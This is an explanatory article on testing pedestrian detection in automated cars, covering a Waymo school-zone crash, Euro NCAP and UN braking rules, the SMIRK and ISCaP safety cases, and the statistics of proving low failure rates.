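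The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph (40 km/h), but a 15 mph (24 km/h) zone had ended about 12 metres earlier. By early September 2026, the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened a separate investigation, describes the SUV as double-parked. Whether the SUV was parked or queuing matters for a speed rule, because a rule that covers only parked vehicles would not apply to a queue. NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

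Waymo presents the crash as a success for its technology. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company says its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. It says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). Waymo introduced its methods for such comparisons in *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022).

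The claim is plausible but limited. With full braking on a dry road, the gap between 14 and 6 mph corresponds to a human who starts braking about 0.3 seconds later than the robotaxi. But the model assumes that the human behaves exactly as the robotaxi did up to the moment of danger, including driving at the same speed. It therefore compares only the drivers' reactions, and can't show whether a careful person would have driven past that queue at 17 mph.

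Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would have already adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. He notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. His *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* makes the same objection to companies that call such crashes physically unavoidable. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, wants Waymo to release its video of the crash, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

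Waymo's figures support Koopman. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. With the same delay and brakes, a car that had kept to the 15 mph limit of the previous stretch would have stopped before it reached her. She had also crossed most of the car's width by the time it hit her, so a slower car might have missed her without stopping. The calculation is simplified, because real brakes take a moment to reach full force, but it suggests that driving 2 mph slower would have helped more than a faster detector.

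Waymo's defenders compare it with the people who drive on such streets. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, a researcher at the University of San Francisco, said that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that a faster impact would have been much worse. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reports that opinion in the city was divided, with critics calling for a suspension and some local advocates siding with Waymo.

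The wider record also favours Waymo. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by IIHS, an American research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four urban areas, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. That figure averages all kinds of streets, and the human drivers include drunk and drowsy ones. It doesn't show how fast a robotaxi should pass a line of stopped cars outside a school, and a company can set that speed without waiting for a better detector.

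## Meeting official rules and safety-rating tests

A company has to meet each market's legal rules to sell a car there, and also has to do well in consumer tests to advertise a good safety rating. In nearly all of these tests, the testers assess the whole car. They check whether it brakes in time, and usually don't look at what the detector reported.

The most detailed tests of robustness come from Euro NCAP, a voluntary European programme that gives new cars up to five stars (European Transport Safety Council, *Euro NCAP*, 2026). Its crash-avoidance tests cover functions that back up a human driver, such as automatic emergency braking. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, explains that a system tuned to a few fixed test points can score well even if it performs much worse after small, realistic changes. Since January 2026,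 Euro NCAP has therefore awarded some points for coping with such changes.

### Points, colours and spot checks

Crash avoidance is one of four stages in the Euro NCAP rating, each worth 100 points. Frontal collisions account for 60 of the crash avoidance points, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. About 80% of the points for frontal collisions go to the standard range, the basic form of each test. Another 10% go to the extended range, which adds higher speeds and less central impacts, and 10% to robustness layers, which are controlled variations such as darkness or clutter.

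Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets out each scenario as a grid. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the rows are car speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, and the columns are the points across the car's front where it would hit the pedestrian if it didn't brake. Before testing, the manufacturer predicts a colour for every square. The table shows the colours for a test at 60 km/h. The protocol gives these figures for a stationary motorcycle and uses the same scale for crossing pedestrians.

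| Colour | Speed at impact | Share of the square's points |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No impact | 100% |
| Yellow | Up to 10 km/h | 75% |
| Orange | Over 10 and up to 20 km/h | 50% |
| Brown | Over 20 and up to 30 km/h | 25% |
| Red | Over 30 km/h | 0% |

For each pedestrian scenario, Euro NCAP picks three squares of the standard range at random, and a laboratory checks the manufacturer's predictions for them on a track. If the manufacturer didn't support its predictions with simulations, it loses a third of the points if one of the three checks fails and all of them if two fail.

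When a car fails a check, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car passes if both succeed. Suppose a car performs as predicted in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent. It would pass a single check with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8², or about 93%, and all three checks about 80% of the time. The checks should catch a manufacturer that greatly exaggerates its car's performance, but they can't measure how often the car fails. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in fewer than 1% of approaches, a laboratory would need about 300 approaches without a failure.

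### Darkness and hidden children in the standard range

The standard range already includes two of the hardest conditions. Half of its points for crossing pedestrians come from tests at night under street lights. Half also come from tests in which a child walks out from behind two parked cars, and these overlap with the first group because they are run both by day and by night.

The parked cars stand 1 metre to the side of the test car, and the child crosses 1 metre beyond the nearest one. If the test car is 1.8 metres wide, the child comes fully into view about 2 metres from the middle of the car's path. At 5 km/h the child covers that distance in 1.4 seconds, while a car at 60 km/h covers 24 metres. With the dry-road friction and 0.4-second delay used for the braking distances, the car would hit the child at about 23 km/h, which is rated brown. Another 0.2 seconds of delay would raise this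 to 33 km/h, which is rated red. Good tyres on a test track may grip better than assumed here, but a few missed frames can still change the colour rating.

This also helps explain the finding by Palao and colleagues that most cars coped with wider ranges of speed and position until time became very short, for example when the hidden child was due to meet the car a quarter of the way across its front. A child walking at 5 km/h reaches that point about 0.3 seconds before the middle.

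Crash records support the emphasis on hidden pedestrians and darkness. Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues, in *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, examined crashes in which a car and a pedestrian crossed paths while both were moving straight ahead. Something obstructed the view in 41% of 1,017 such crashes in Germany. In Sweden, 57% of 79 fatal crashes of this type happened at night, dusk or dawn.

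### The perception layers

Euro NCAP divides its robustness layers into two groups. One group, the decision and control layers, changes how the car or its target moves. For example, a person instead of a robot may drive the test car, or the pedestrian may walk 3 km/h faster. For each scenario, Euro NCAP picks one of these layers at random and adds it to the track checks.

The eight perception layers change what the sensors receive.

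| Perception layer | What changes | Track check |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | A different kind of vehicle or road user, such as a lorry instead of a car | No |
| Target appearance | Different colour, shape or accessories | No |
| Adverse weather | Rain, fog, or dirt, ice and moisture | No |
| Darkness | Light of 1 lux, in scenarios otherwise tested only by day | On request |
| Sun glare | Low sun | No |
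| Headlamp glare | Headlights of a stationary car in the next lane, at night | On request |
| Clutter | Street furniture or other road users near the target | On request |
| Obstruction | A different arrangement of the objects that hide the target | On request |

"On request" means Euro NCAP may order a track check but does not do so routinely. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies the layouts precisely enough for two laboratories to set up the same test. For a pedestrian crossing from the near side, it lists nine kinds of clutter, including a lamppost 23 centimetres thick, a litter bin, four bollards, two parked bicycles and a second pedestrian standing still. Most of these objects stand 1 to 1.5 metres from the walking pedestrian's path.

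The hidden-child test has three variations: a shorter walk before the impact point, a path between the two parked vehicles, and the same vehicles in reverse order. The order matters because the vehicle next to the child's path is normally a small car with a bonnet only 65 to 85 centimetres high at its front edge, so the child's head may be visible above it. In the reversed version, that vehicle is a small SUV, which could hide the child for longer.

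If Euro NCAP orders a check of darkness, headlamp glare or obstruction, the result only has to be better than red. The same rule applies to clutter around a pedestrian crossing straight ahead. A car that approaches at 60 km/h and hits the pedestrian dummy at 30 km/h would therefore pass.

The points at stake are also small. In the hidden-child scenario, ten layers share 0.25 points, so the layer that tests a new arrangement of parked cars is worth 0.025 of the 100 points for crash avoidance. That is too little to justify a better detector, though a manufacturer may gain more if the same improvement helps in many scenarios.

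A car can earn robustness points in a scenario only if it earns at least 50% of that scenario's standard-range points. This rule stops manufacturers from using robustness points to make up for poor basic performance. However, a car with full marks in the standard and extended ranges would still get about 54 of the 60 points for frontal collisions, even if it coped with none of the robustness layers. Palao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect robustness to count for more in later versions. Euro NCAP plans the next version for 2029.

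### Relying on manufacturers' evidence

For most perception layers, Euro NCAP relies on evidence that manufacturers submit on its form, the *Field Data Template* (2026). Manufacturers tick the layers they claim for each type of road user, then describe their sensors, methods and recorded driving. The form has spaces for the detection rate, classification accuracy and false-braking rate. It requires at least three video clips, each 3 to 5 seconds long, for every claim.

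Some of these are better measures of safety than benchmark scores, because the detection rate counts only objects that could matter for emergency braking, and the false-positive rate counts actual braking.

However, manufacturers may leave these figures blank if they are unavailable or commercially sensitive, and the form sets no minimum for any of them. Its stated purpose is to assess whether the manufacturer has made reasonable efforts to validate the system. Some loss of performance in bad conditions is acceptable if the function remains available and the manufacturer can justify the loss.

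There are good reasons to use manufacturers' recordings. Testers can't reproduce the same fog or low sun on a track for every car, while a manufacturer may have recordings from many countries and seasons. Track tests also use dummies, which are a poor way to test unusual appearance. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues point out in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* that detectors learn to recognise real people and vehicles. A detector that misses a dummy in an odd costume might still find a person dressed that way.

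The objection is that the manufacturer chooses the clips. A detector that misses nine out of ten pedestrians in fog would still produce three successful clips from about 30 encounters. The form also groups rain, fog and dirt together and does not require separate clips for each. A short clip of a successful detection does not show whether the detector had consecutive misses in other encounters.

Palao and colleagues concede that for these layers the programme is "not fully independent", and call the arrangement transitional. This is probably acceptable for a rating for a few years, because the layers carry few points and Euro NCAP can order track checks for some of them. But the points do not prove that a car meets a robustness requirement in fog. Euro NCAP could strengthen the evidence without building a fog track by having an outsider choose recordings at random, label the pedestrians and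 publish the miss rate for each condition.

### Cones, parked cars and partly hidden pedestrians

While developing the layers, Euro NCAP's researchers tried many variations on four vehicles. Palao and colleagues report that some of the vehicles did well in the basic tests but braked far less when the researchers made seemingly minor changes to the scene. These changes included:

- traffic cones along the car's path
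- a car parked on the near side while a cyclist crossed from the far side
- an object or vehicle that hid part of a pedestrian.

The first two changes leave the person in full view, so we might expect a detector that works well in an empty scene to handle them. The researchers also tried a pedestrian in a dark dress, one in a high-visibility jacket, two people walking together and someone jogging on the spot. When the target was a stationary car, they turned it by 45, 135 or 180 degrees. Small changes in the target's angle had disproportionately large effects on some vehicles.

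Across the trials, changing the target's speed, direction or starting position caused a large loss more often than changing the scene did. Recognition may still matter just as much, because a pedestrian who starts closer to the car's path also gives the detector less time.

The trials show that success in a standard test can depend on details of the scene, but not how common this is among new cars. The paper doesn't name the four vehicles or give the number of runs or the speeds at impact, and it classifies each result only by the rough share of runs affected. The trials also couldn't show whether the detector missed the person or the braking software didn't act on a detection.

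### One camera and one radar

Perez and colleagues studied the sensors separately. The testing company Applus+ IDIADA fitted one camera and one radar to a saloon car, and the researchers recorded the objects each sensor's software reported. They compared these reports with satellite position measurements accurate to about 2 centimetres. All the targets were cars.

Darkness badly affected the camera, which detected the target less often and made larger errors in the target's distance and speed. Turning the target car also reduced the camera's detection at 100 to 150 metres and increased its distance errors at shorter range. Clutter made no significant difference to the camera. The radar's performance hardly changed in any condition, apart from a sideways position error when the target was turned and some small distance errors.

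The sensor study's result for clutter does not contradict the trials on whole vehicles, where cones and parked cars sharply reduced braking in some cases, because the two studies measured different things. The clutter in the sensor study included a vehicle beside a stationary target car, while the vehicle trials put cones and parked cars around pedestrians and cyclists, who are smaller and harder to detect. The sensor study also checked only the list of detected objects, not how the car responded. A car could still fail to brake for a pedestrian its camera had correctly detected among traffic cones, because its software predicted the pedestrian's path wrongly or needed a higher confidence level before braking.

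Clutter affected only some vehicles, so one camera coping with it doesn't contradict that result either. The opposite could happen in darkness, where the camera does badly but the car still brakes because its radar has detected the vehicle ahead.

The sensor study may also have missed one kind of error. It counted a detection as the target if it lay within 5 metres of the target's true position, or within 15% of the target's distance. The camera could therefore miss the target, detect the vehicle beside it, perhaps 3.5 metres away, and still be scored as correct. If this happened consistently, it would have shown up as a large sideways error, but occasional cases might not have.

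Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting their control software, a one-off cost, instead of paying for better sensors in every car. That is plausible for the target movements they tested, but less convincing for perception, because their camera performed much worse in the dark. They also didn't test weather, sun glare or unusual targets, which they expect to have a significant effect.

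Testers could find out why a car fails among cones by recording the detector and tracker outputs and the brake command in the same run. Engineers need to know the cause to fix the car, but Euro NCAP has little interest in identifying it because a buyer needs to know only whether the car stops.

### The American braking standard

Unlike safety ratings, government safety standards are legally binding on carmakers. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. NHTSA issued it in 2024 and set a compliance date of 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The main trade association for carmakers challenged the standard in court in January 2025, so a company should check the current text and dates before planning around them.

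The standard has tests for stopped, slower and braking vehicles ahead, in which the car must avoid a collision at up to 100 km/h. At the highest of these speeds, the driver also brakes, but not hard enough. The pedestrian tests, as issued, are:

| What the pedestrian dummy does | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walks across from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult runs across from the left | 10–60 km/h | Day |
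| Child runs out from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult stands in the car's path | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult walks ahead in the same direction | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux, and darkness tests at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. In the dark tests, the camera depends almost entirely on the car's headlights, and testers use both low and high beams. To pass, the car must not touch the dummy, which is much stricter than Euro NCAP's "better than red" requirement for its robustness layers.

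The American tests are still narrower, because they include the hidden child only in daylight, while Euro NCAP also runs its version at night. A car could therefore pass every American test and still do badly when a pedestrian is hidden from view at night.

There are also two tests for false alarms. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate in the road, and then at the same speed between two parked cars, and must not brake sharply on its own either time. These tests help catch a system that brakes for everything, but two scenes can't establish how often it would brake for shadows or reflections in ordinary traffic.

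These tests all assess the vehicle's behaviour. A pass shows that the car recognised a standard dummy, or at least an obstacle, early enough in that run. It doesn't establish the detector's miss rate, and a detector that misclassified a pedestrian dummy as a bicycle could still pass if the car braked.

### UN Regulation 152

The EU, Japan and many other countries apply the UN's vehicle regulations, but the United States doesn't. UN Regulation 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. In the EU, automatic braking for pedestrians became compulsory for new models in July 2024 and for all new cars in July 2026.

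In the pedestrian test, a child-sized dummy crosses at 5 km/h in light of at least 2,000 lux. Under the original version, a car must avoid the dummy at speeds up to 30 km/h. Between 30 and 60 km/h, it only has to slow down by a set amount. It must also avoid a stationary car at speeds up to about 40 km/h.

The regulation leaves out most of the difficult conditions. Its performance figures apply to a pedestrian in full view and in an unambiguous situation, which excludes, for example, a group of pedestrians. It includes no test in darkness or with a pedestrian behind an obstruction. In other conditions, the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy, but the regulation sets no minimum performance.

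The regulation's section titled "Robustness of the system" uses "robustness" to mean repeatability. Testers run each test twice and may repeat it once if a run fails. The car needs two successful runs, and no more than 10% of all runs in a category may fail. Like the American standard, the regulation tests only whether the car brakes. A company whose cars drive at dusk among parked vehicles can't use this approval as evidence that its detector works in those conditions.

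### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 automated driving systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h. An amendment in force since 2023 allows speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

The car must avoid a stationary vehicle or other obstacle that blocks its lane. When travelling at up to 60 km/h, it must also avoid a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h, even though pedestrians are banned from these roads. Tests take place in conditions in which the system is allowed to operate, but the regulation doesn't set a light level for them or require a test with a hidden pedestrian.

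Regulation 157 also tests recognition directly, unlike the braking rules. The manufacturer must declare how far ahead the system can detect other road users, which must be at least 46 metres for driving at up to 60 km/h. Testers check the declared range with targets that include a motorcycle and a stationary pedestrian, placed in the car's lane and at the outer edges of the neighbouring lanes. The system must also detect when weather or dirt shortens its range and respond, for example by slowing down or handing over to the driver.

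This comes closer to a robustness requirement than a braking test alone, because it links speed to the distance at which the car can detect an object. At 60 km/h, the braking formula gives 33 metres on a dry road but 60 metres on a slippery one (including the fixed 6 metres). A car with a detection range of exactly 46 metres would therefore have to slow down on a slippery road, even in clear air. The regulation still doesn't specify what share of objects within range the system must detect.

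### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

The UN has also drafted a regulation for automated driving systems in general, including robotaxis on city streets, and scheduled the deciding vote for June 2026. A new UN regulation takes at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so this one would become binding at about the start of 2027 at the earliest.

Under the draft, the manufacturer defines the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to drive, and must show that the system drives at least as safely in those conditions as a competent and careful human. The draft does not set fixed test speeds, light levels or obstruction cases for every vehicle, because a motorway lorry and a city robotaxi face different conditions. Authorities would assess the company's safety management and its safety case, run tests on tracks and public roads,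 and require reports once the vehicles are in use.

These tests would again mainly examine how the vehicle behaves, but assessors could also ask for evidence about recognition. For a robotaxi that drives at dusk in the rain, the company would have to propose its own limits for missed pedestrians, and the assessors would have to decide whether those limits are strict enough.

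## Arguing that the requirement has been met

Official tests mostly check whether a car brakes in a few fixed scenes, so passing them doesn't show that a detector meets its robustness requirement. To show that, a company writes a safety case, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The claim might be that the car detects pedestrians reliably enough at dusk in the rain. The evidence could include test results, braking calculations and records of how the company collected its data. Setting out the argument lets an assessor look for weak points, such as rain recordings made only in drizzle.

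Salay and colleagues follow computer scientist John Rushby's principle that each step within the argument should follow logically from the claims below it, and only the lowest claims should depend on generalising from tests. An assessor can then check the logic separately and concentrate on whether the tests justify those lowest claims.

### SMIRK's requirements

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an experimental pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. The researchers also released the software and data. Their safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 pieces of documentation, from safety requirements to test logs.

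When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, an autoencoder, then compresses and reconstructs the part of the image around the object. A poor reconstruction suggests the object is unlike anything in the training data, so SMIRK doesn't brake for it. This check is meant to prevent needless braking, which a driver can't counteract.

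The main requirements for recognition are:

- an accuracy of 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres
- a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres
- false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres
- no more than one miss in 99% of all sequences of five frames
- a speed of at least 10 images a second.

The 93% accuracy requirement comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and earlier research inspired the limits on misses and false positives. Borg and colleagues checked the 4-second trigger against braking distances. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car travels 78 metres in that time, which fits the 80-metre range. But they didn't derive the required accuracy or the miss-rate limit from an acceptable number of crashes, so SMIRK could meet both requirements and still miss too many pedestrians.

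### SMIRK's data and test results

Borg and colleagues wrote separate requirements for the data and made a table linking them to the requirements for recognition. For example, SMIRK must recognise pedestrians of any size in the image, so the data must include people at distances from 10 to 100 metres. A script generated the images using eight pedestrian figures, each in 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. The developers used three figures for training and two for their own tests. Engineers from outside the development team ran the final tests with the other three figures, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.

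| Final tests | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK easily met the speed requirement, and Borg and colleagues conclude that it met all the others too. However, they apply a 3% limit to the last row, while the written requirement allows only 1%. Under the written requirement, neither version meets every requirement, because the detector alone produces too many false positives and adding the autoencoder produces too many sequences with repeated misses. Outsiders can find this discrepancy only because the safety case is public.

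The autoencoder wrongly rejected pedestrians in 2,762 images, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these showed the construction worker. A check designed to prevent needless braking therefore made SMIRK worse at recognising one kind of person. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object the autoencoder has rejected once, so a single mistake can cause a long run of misses.

Tests of the whole system then covered 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 combinations to include every pair of conditions. SMIRK started braking immediately in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which had no room to stop. Both runs counted as passes because the requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent. The tests therefore support a claim that SMIRK brakes promptly, but not that it avoids collisions.

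### What SMIRK's operational design domain leaves out

SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) consists of single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, clean sensors, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. There are no parked cars or hedges beside the road that could hide a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues chose such a narrow domain so that they could complete the safety case, and they warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

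In the SMIRK evaluation, pedestrians count as occluded only if they are partly outside the camera's view. With the autoencoder, SMIRK missed 22% of these pedestrians, about three times the 7% limit. This barely affects the overall miss rate because they appear in only about 1% of the images of pedestrians within 50 metres. A person entering the camera's view close to the car may be in immediate danger, so the requirement should have had a separate limit for these cases.

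The simulator also makes false positives easier to avoid. Nothing appears beside the road unless the researchers add it. The final tests used only cubes and pyramids as objects that SMIRK should ignore, whereas a real country road has gateposts, animals and scarecrows.

### From detector errors to crashes

SMIRK's safety case doesn't estimate how often its recognition errors would cause a crash. Salay and colleagues designed a template for that part of the argument, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP). For each dangerous scenario, it multiplies three probabilities:

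P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(dangerous misses | scenario) × P(crash | dangerous misses)

The vertical bar means "given". The company then splits the middle term by the conditions that affect recognition:

P(dangerous misses | scenario) = Σ P(condition) × P(dangerous misses | condition)

They applied the template to PointPillars, a lidar detector, using KITTI data and the example of a stopped car ahead. The approach to the stopped car lasts at most 55 frames, and they cautiously assumed that failing to detect it in any 14 of those frames would cause a crash.

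| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Images tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Share in which the detector missed the car ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that share (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting limit on the chance of 14 misses | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

The calculated upper limit on the overall chance of a crash is about 1 in 10,000 encounters. Crowded scenes account for 89% of that figure, although the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them than in other scenes. They contribute so much because the detector was tested on only 67 crowded images, with three misses (4.5%). If it had missed the same share in 1,479 crowded images, the overall limit would have been about 1 in 88,000. The company can use this calculation to decide which tests to run next.

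The calculation also assumes that misses are independent between frames. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If 1 stopped car in 1,000 were missed in every frame, the crash rate would be ten times their limit.

### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 ask for

Two documents set out what such an argument should contain. One is UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and lists hazards and common mistakes that the company must address or justify leaving out. It also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the safety case's claims still hold once the vehicles are in use.

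ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with artificial intelligence in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It asks the company to derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, manage the training and test data, verify the component, argue that it is safe enough and monitor it after release. (PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.)

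Neither document sets a maximum miss rate or a required number of test kilometres, so a company that complies with them still has to derive its own limits.

### How many encounters are enough

Suppose the company claims that its detector fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with half-hidden pedestrians. If the true failure rate is p and encounters are independent, the chance of no failures in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

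p ≈ 3 / n

The company therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 47,000 in total, and if two occur, about 63,000. It should also aim for a detector that is much better than the limit, because one that fails in 1 in 20,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, would complete 30,000 without a failure only 22% of the time.

These numbers apply to each condition separately, because even thousands of successes in daylight are not evidence about performance in darkness. A company that makes the same claim for twelve conditions therefore needs 360,000 encounters without a failure.

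Stricter limits take far more encounters to demonstrate. The earlier calculation for a stopped car allowed one failure in 200,000 obstructed encounters, which would take 600,000 obstructed encounters without a failure to demonstrate. If there were a stopped car every 500 metres and the view were obstructed in 1% of encounters, the company would have to drive about 30 million kilometres to collect them. It could greatly reduce this distance by seeking out or staging obstructed encounters.

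### The RAND estimate

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, used similar statistics to estimate how far self-driving cars must travel to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they calculated that the cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death. This would show, with 95% confidence, a rate of no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule above gives the same answer:

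3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take more than twelve years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

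The estimate covers the whole vehicle, including its brakes and planner, and uses an event so rare that most test drives provide no information about it. Recognition failures are more common, so a company can measure them with less driving, but it then has to argue how often they lead to a crash. ISCaP is meant for that step. Even if a vehicle recognised 30,000 stopped cars without a failure, which might take 15,000 kilometres of driving, the company could not rule out a failure every 5,000 kilometres.

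### Why similar encounters count for less

The figure of 30,000 assumes that each encounter is independent of the others. If a test car passes the same 300 parked cars 100 times each, it records 30,000 encounters but only 300 different cars. A common correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of encounters in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With 100 encounters per car and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 encounters are worth about 2,750. The company could then claim only that the detector fails in fewer than about 1 in 900 encounters.

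SMIRK's final tests used more than 200,000 images but only three pedestrian figures. The images give a good measure of how distance and angle affect recognition of those three. They provide little evidence of how SMIRK would perform with a fourth person, particularly since the autoencoder did much worse with the construction worker than with the other two.

### Software updates

Developers often retrain a detector, and the new version can be better in some conditions but worse in others. The smaller lidar detector, for example, improved on corrupted scans but got worse on clean ones. Thirty thousand encounters without a failure by the old version therefore don't establish the failure rate of the new one.

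A company can reuse much of its safety case when it updates the detector. In ISCaP, the scenarios, the test images and the estimates of how often each condition occurs usually stay the same. The company runs the new detector on the stored images, updates the miss rates and recalculates the crash risk. If the update also changes the tracker or planner, the company has to check again how many misses would cause a crash.

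Testing many versions makes it more likely that one passes by luck. A detector that fails in exactly 1 in 10,000 encounters has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a company tries 20 such versions, each on fresh encounters, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing the same recordings doesn't solve this, because developers gradually adapt the detector to them. The company should keep some recordings for a final test and replace them once it has used them to choose a version.

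### Simulation and importance sampling

A simulator can repeat thousands of dangerous encounters after every update without endangering anyone. Importance sampling makes this more efficient by testing rare, dangerous conditions more often than they occur on the road, then weighting the results to correct for it:

weight = share of encounters on the road / share of encounters in the test

Suppose 1% of encounters on the road are obstructed, but the company makes them half of its 10,000 simulated encounters. Each obstructed encounter then has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.02. If the detector fails in 20 of the 5,000 obstructed encounters and none of the clear ones, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 1 in 25,000. An ordinary sample of 10,000 would include only about 100 obstructed encounters and probably no failures.

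A smaller sample is enough only if the company knows where the failures are. Even if 5,000 clear encounters produce no failures, their failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 5,000. Since clear encounters make up 99% of driving, they could add about 15 times as many failures as the estimate includes. The company still needs a large sample of clear encounters to rule this out.

The weights are also only as accurate as the company's estimate of how often each condition occurs on the road, and weighting can't correct for unrealistic images. Results in simulated fog did not predict performance in real fog well, so the company has to run some of the same encounters on real roads or a track and check that the detector fails about as often as it did in simulation.

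### Conditions the safety case doesn't list

A more basic objection is that a safety case can only cover conditions that somebody thought of. ISCaP includes a term for the risk from unlisted scenarios, and Salay and colleagues suggest basing that term on an American list of crash types that covers 99.4% of reported crashes. They note that this assumes automated cars crash in the same ways as human drivers. The Tempe crash is a reason to doubt that assumption, because the car's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier movements each time it reclassified her, which a human driver wouldn't do.

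The objection is correct, and calculation cannot resolve it. A company can still reduce the number of unlisted conditions, limit the harm they cause and find them sooner.

Restricting the ODD reduces the number of unlisted hazards a car can meet, since a car that never drives at night can't meet the night-time ones. But the car has to recognise when it is leaving its permitted conditions. Salvi and colleagues excluded dark city streets, which they described using the brightness, contrast and clarity of one typical image. They assumed that a separate monitor would recognise such streets but didn't build one. Someone would still have to decide how closely a street must match that image before the car stops driving itself.

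Staged release limits the harm from unlisted conditions. Suppose one such condition causes a failure once every 100,000 kilometres. Twenty cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day would have about one failure in 25 days, while 2,000 cars would have four a day. A small fleet therefore gives the company a chance to fix the problem before many people are at risk. The method works poorly for rarer conditions. If the failure occurred once every 10 million kilometres, the twenty cars would take nearly seven years on average to have one such failure. People who share the road with those first cars also bear the risk without having agreed to it.

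The company therefore has to keep monitoring after the full release. Czarnecki and Salay argue that extensive field testing is necessary to discover unknown conditions, and propose measuring how often cars in use meet inputs unlike their training data. A rise in that rate would be a sign that the company's test data no longer match conditions on the road. It wouldn't reveal pedestrians missed in ordinary-looking scenes, so people also have to check random recordings.

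Monitoring is only useful if the company decides beforehand what result would invalidate its claim. If the safety case assumes an obstructed view in 1% of encounters and the fleet records 5%, the company should slow the cars or narrow their operational design domain (ODD) until it has evidence that they are safe enough at the higher rate.
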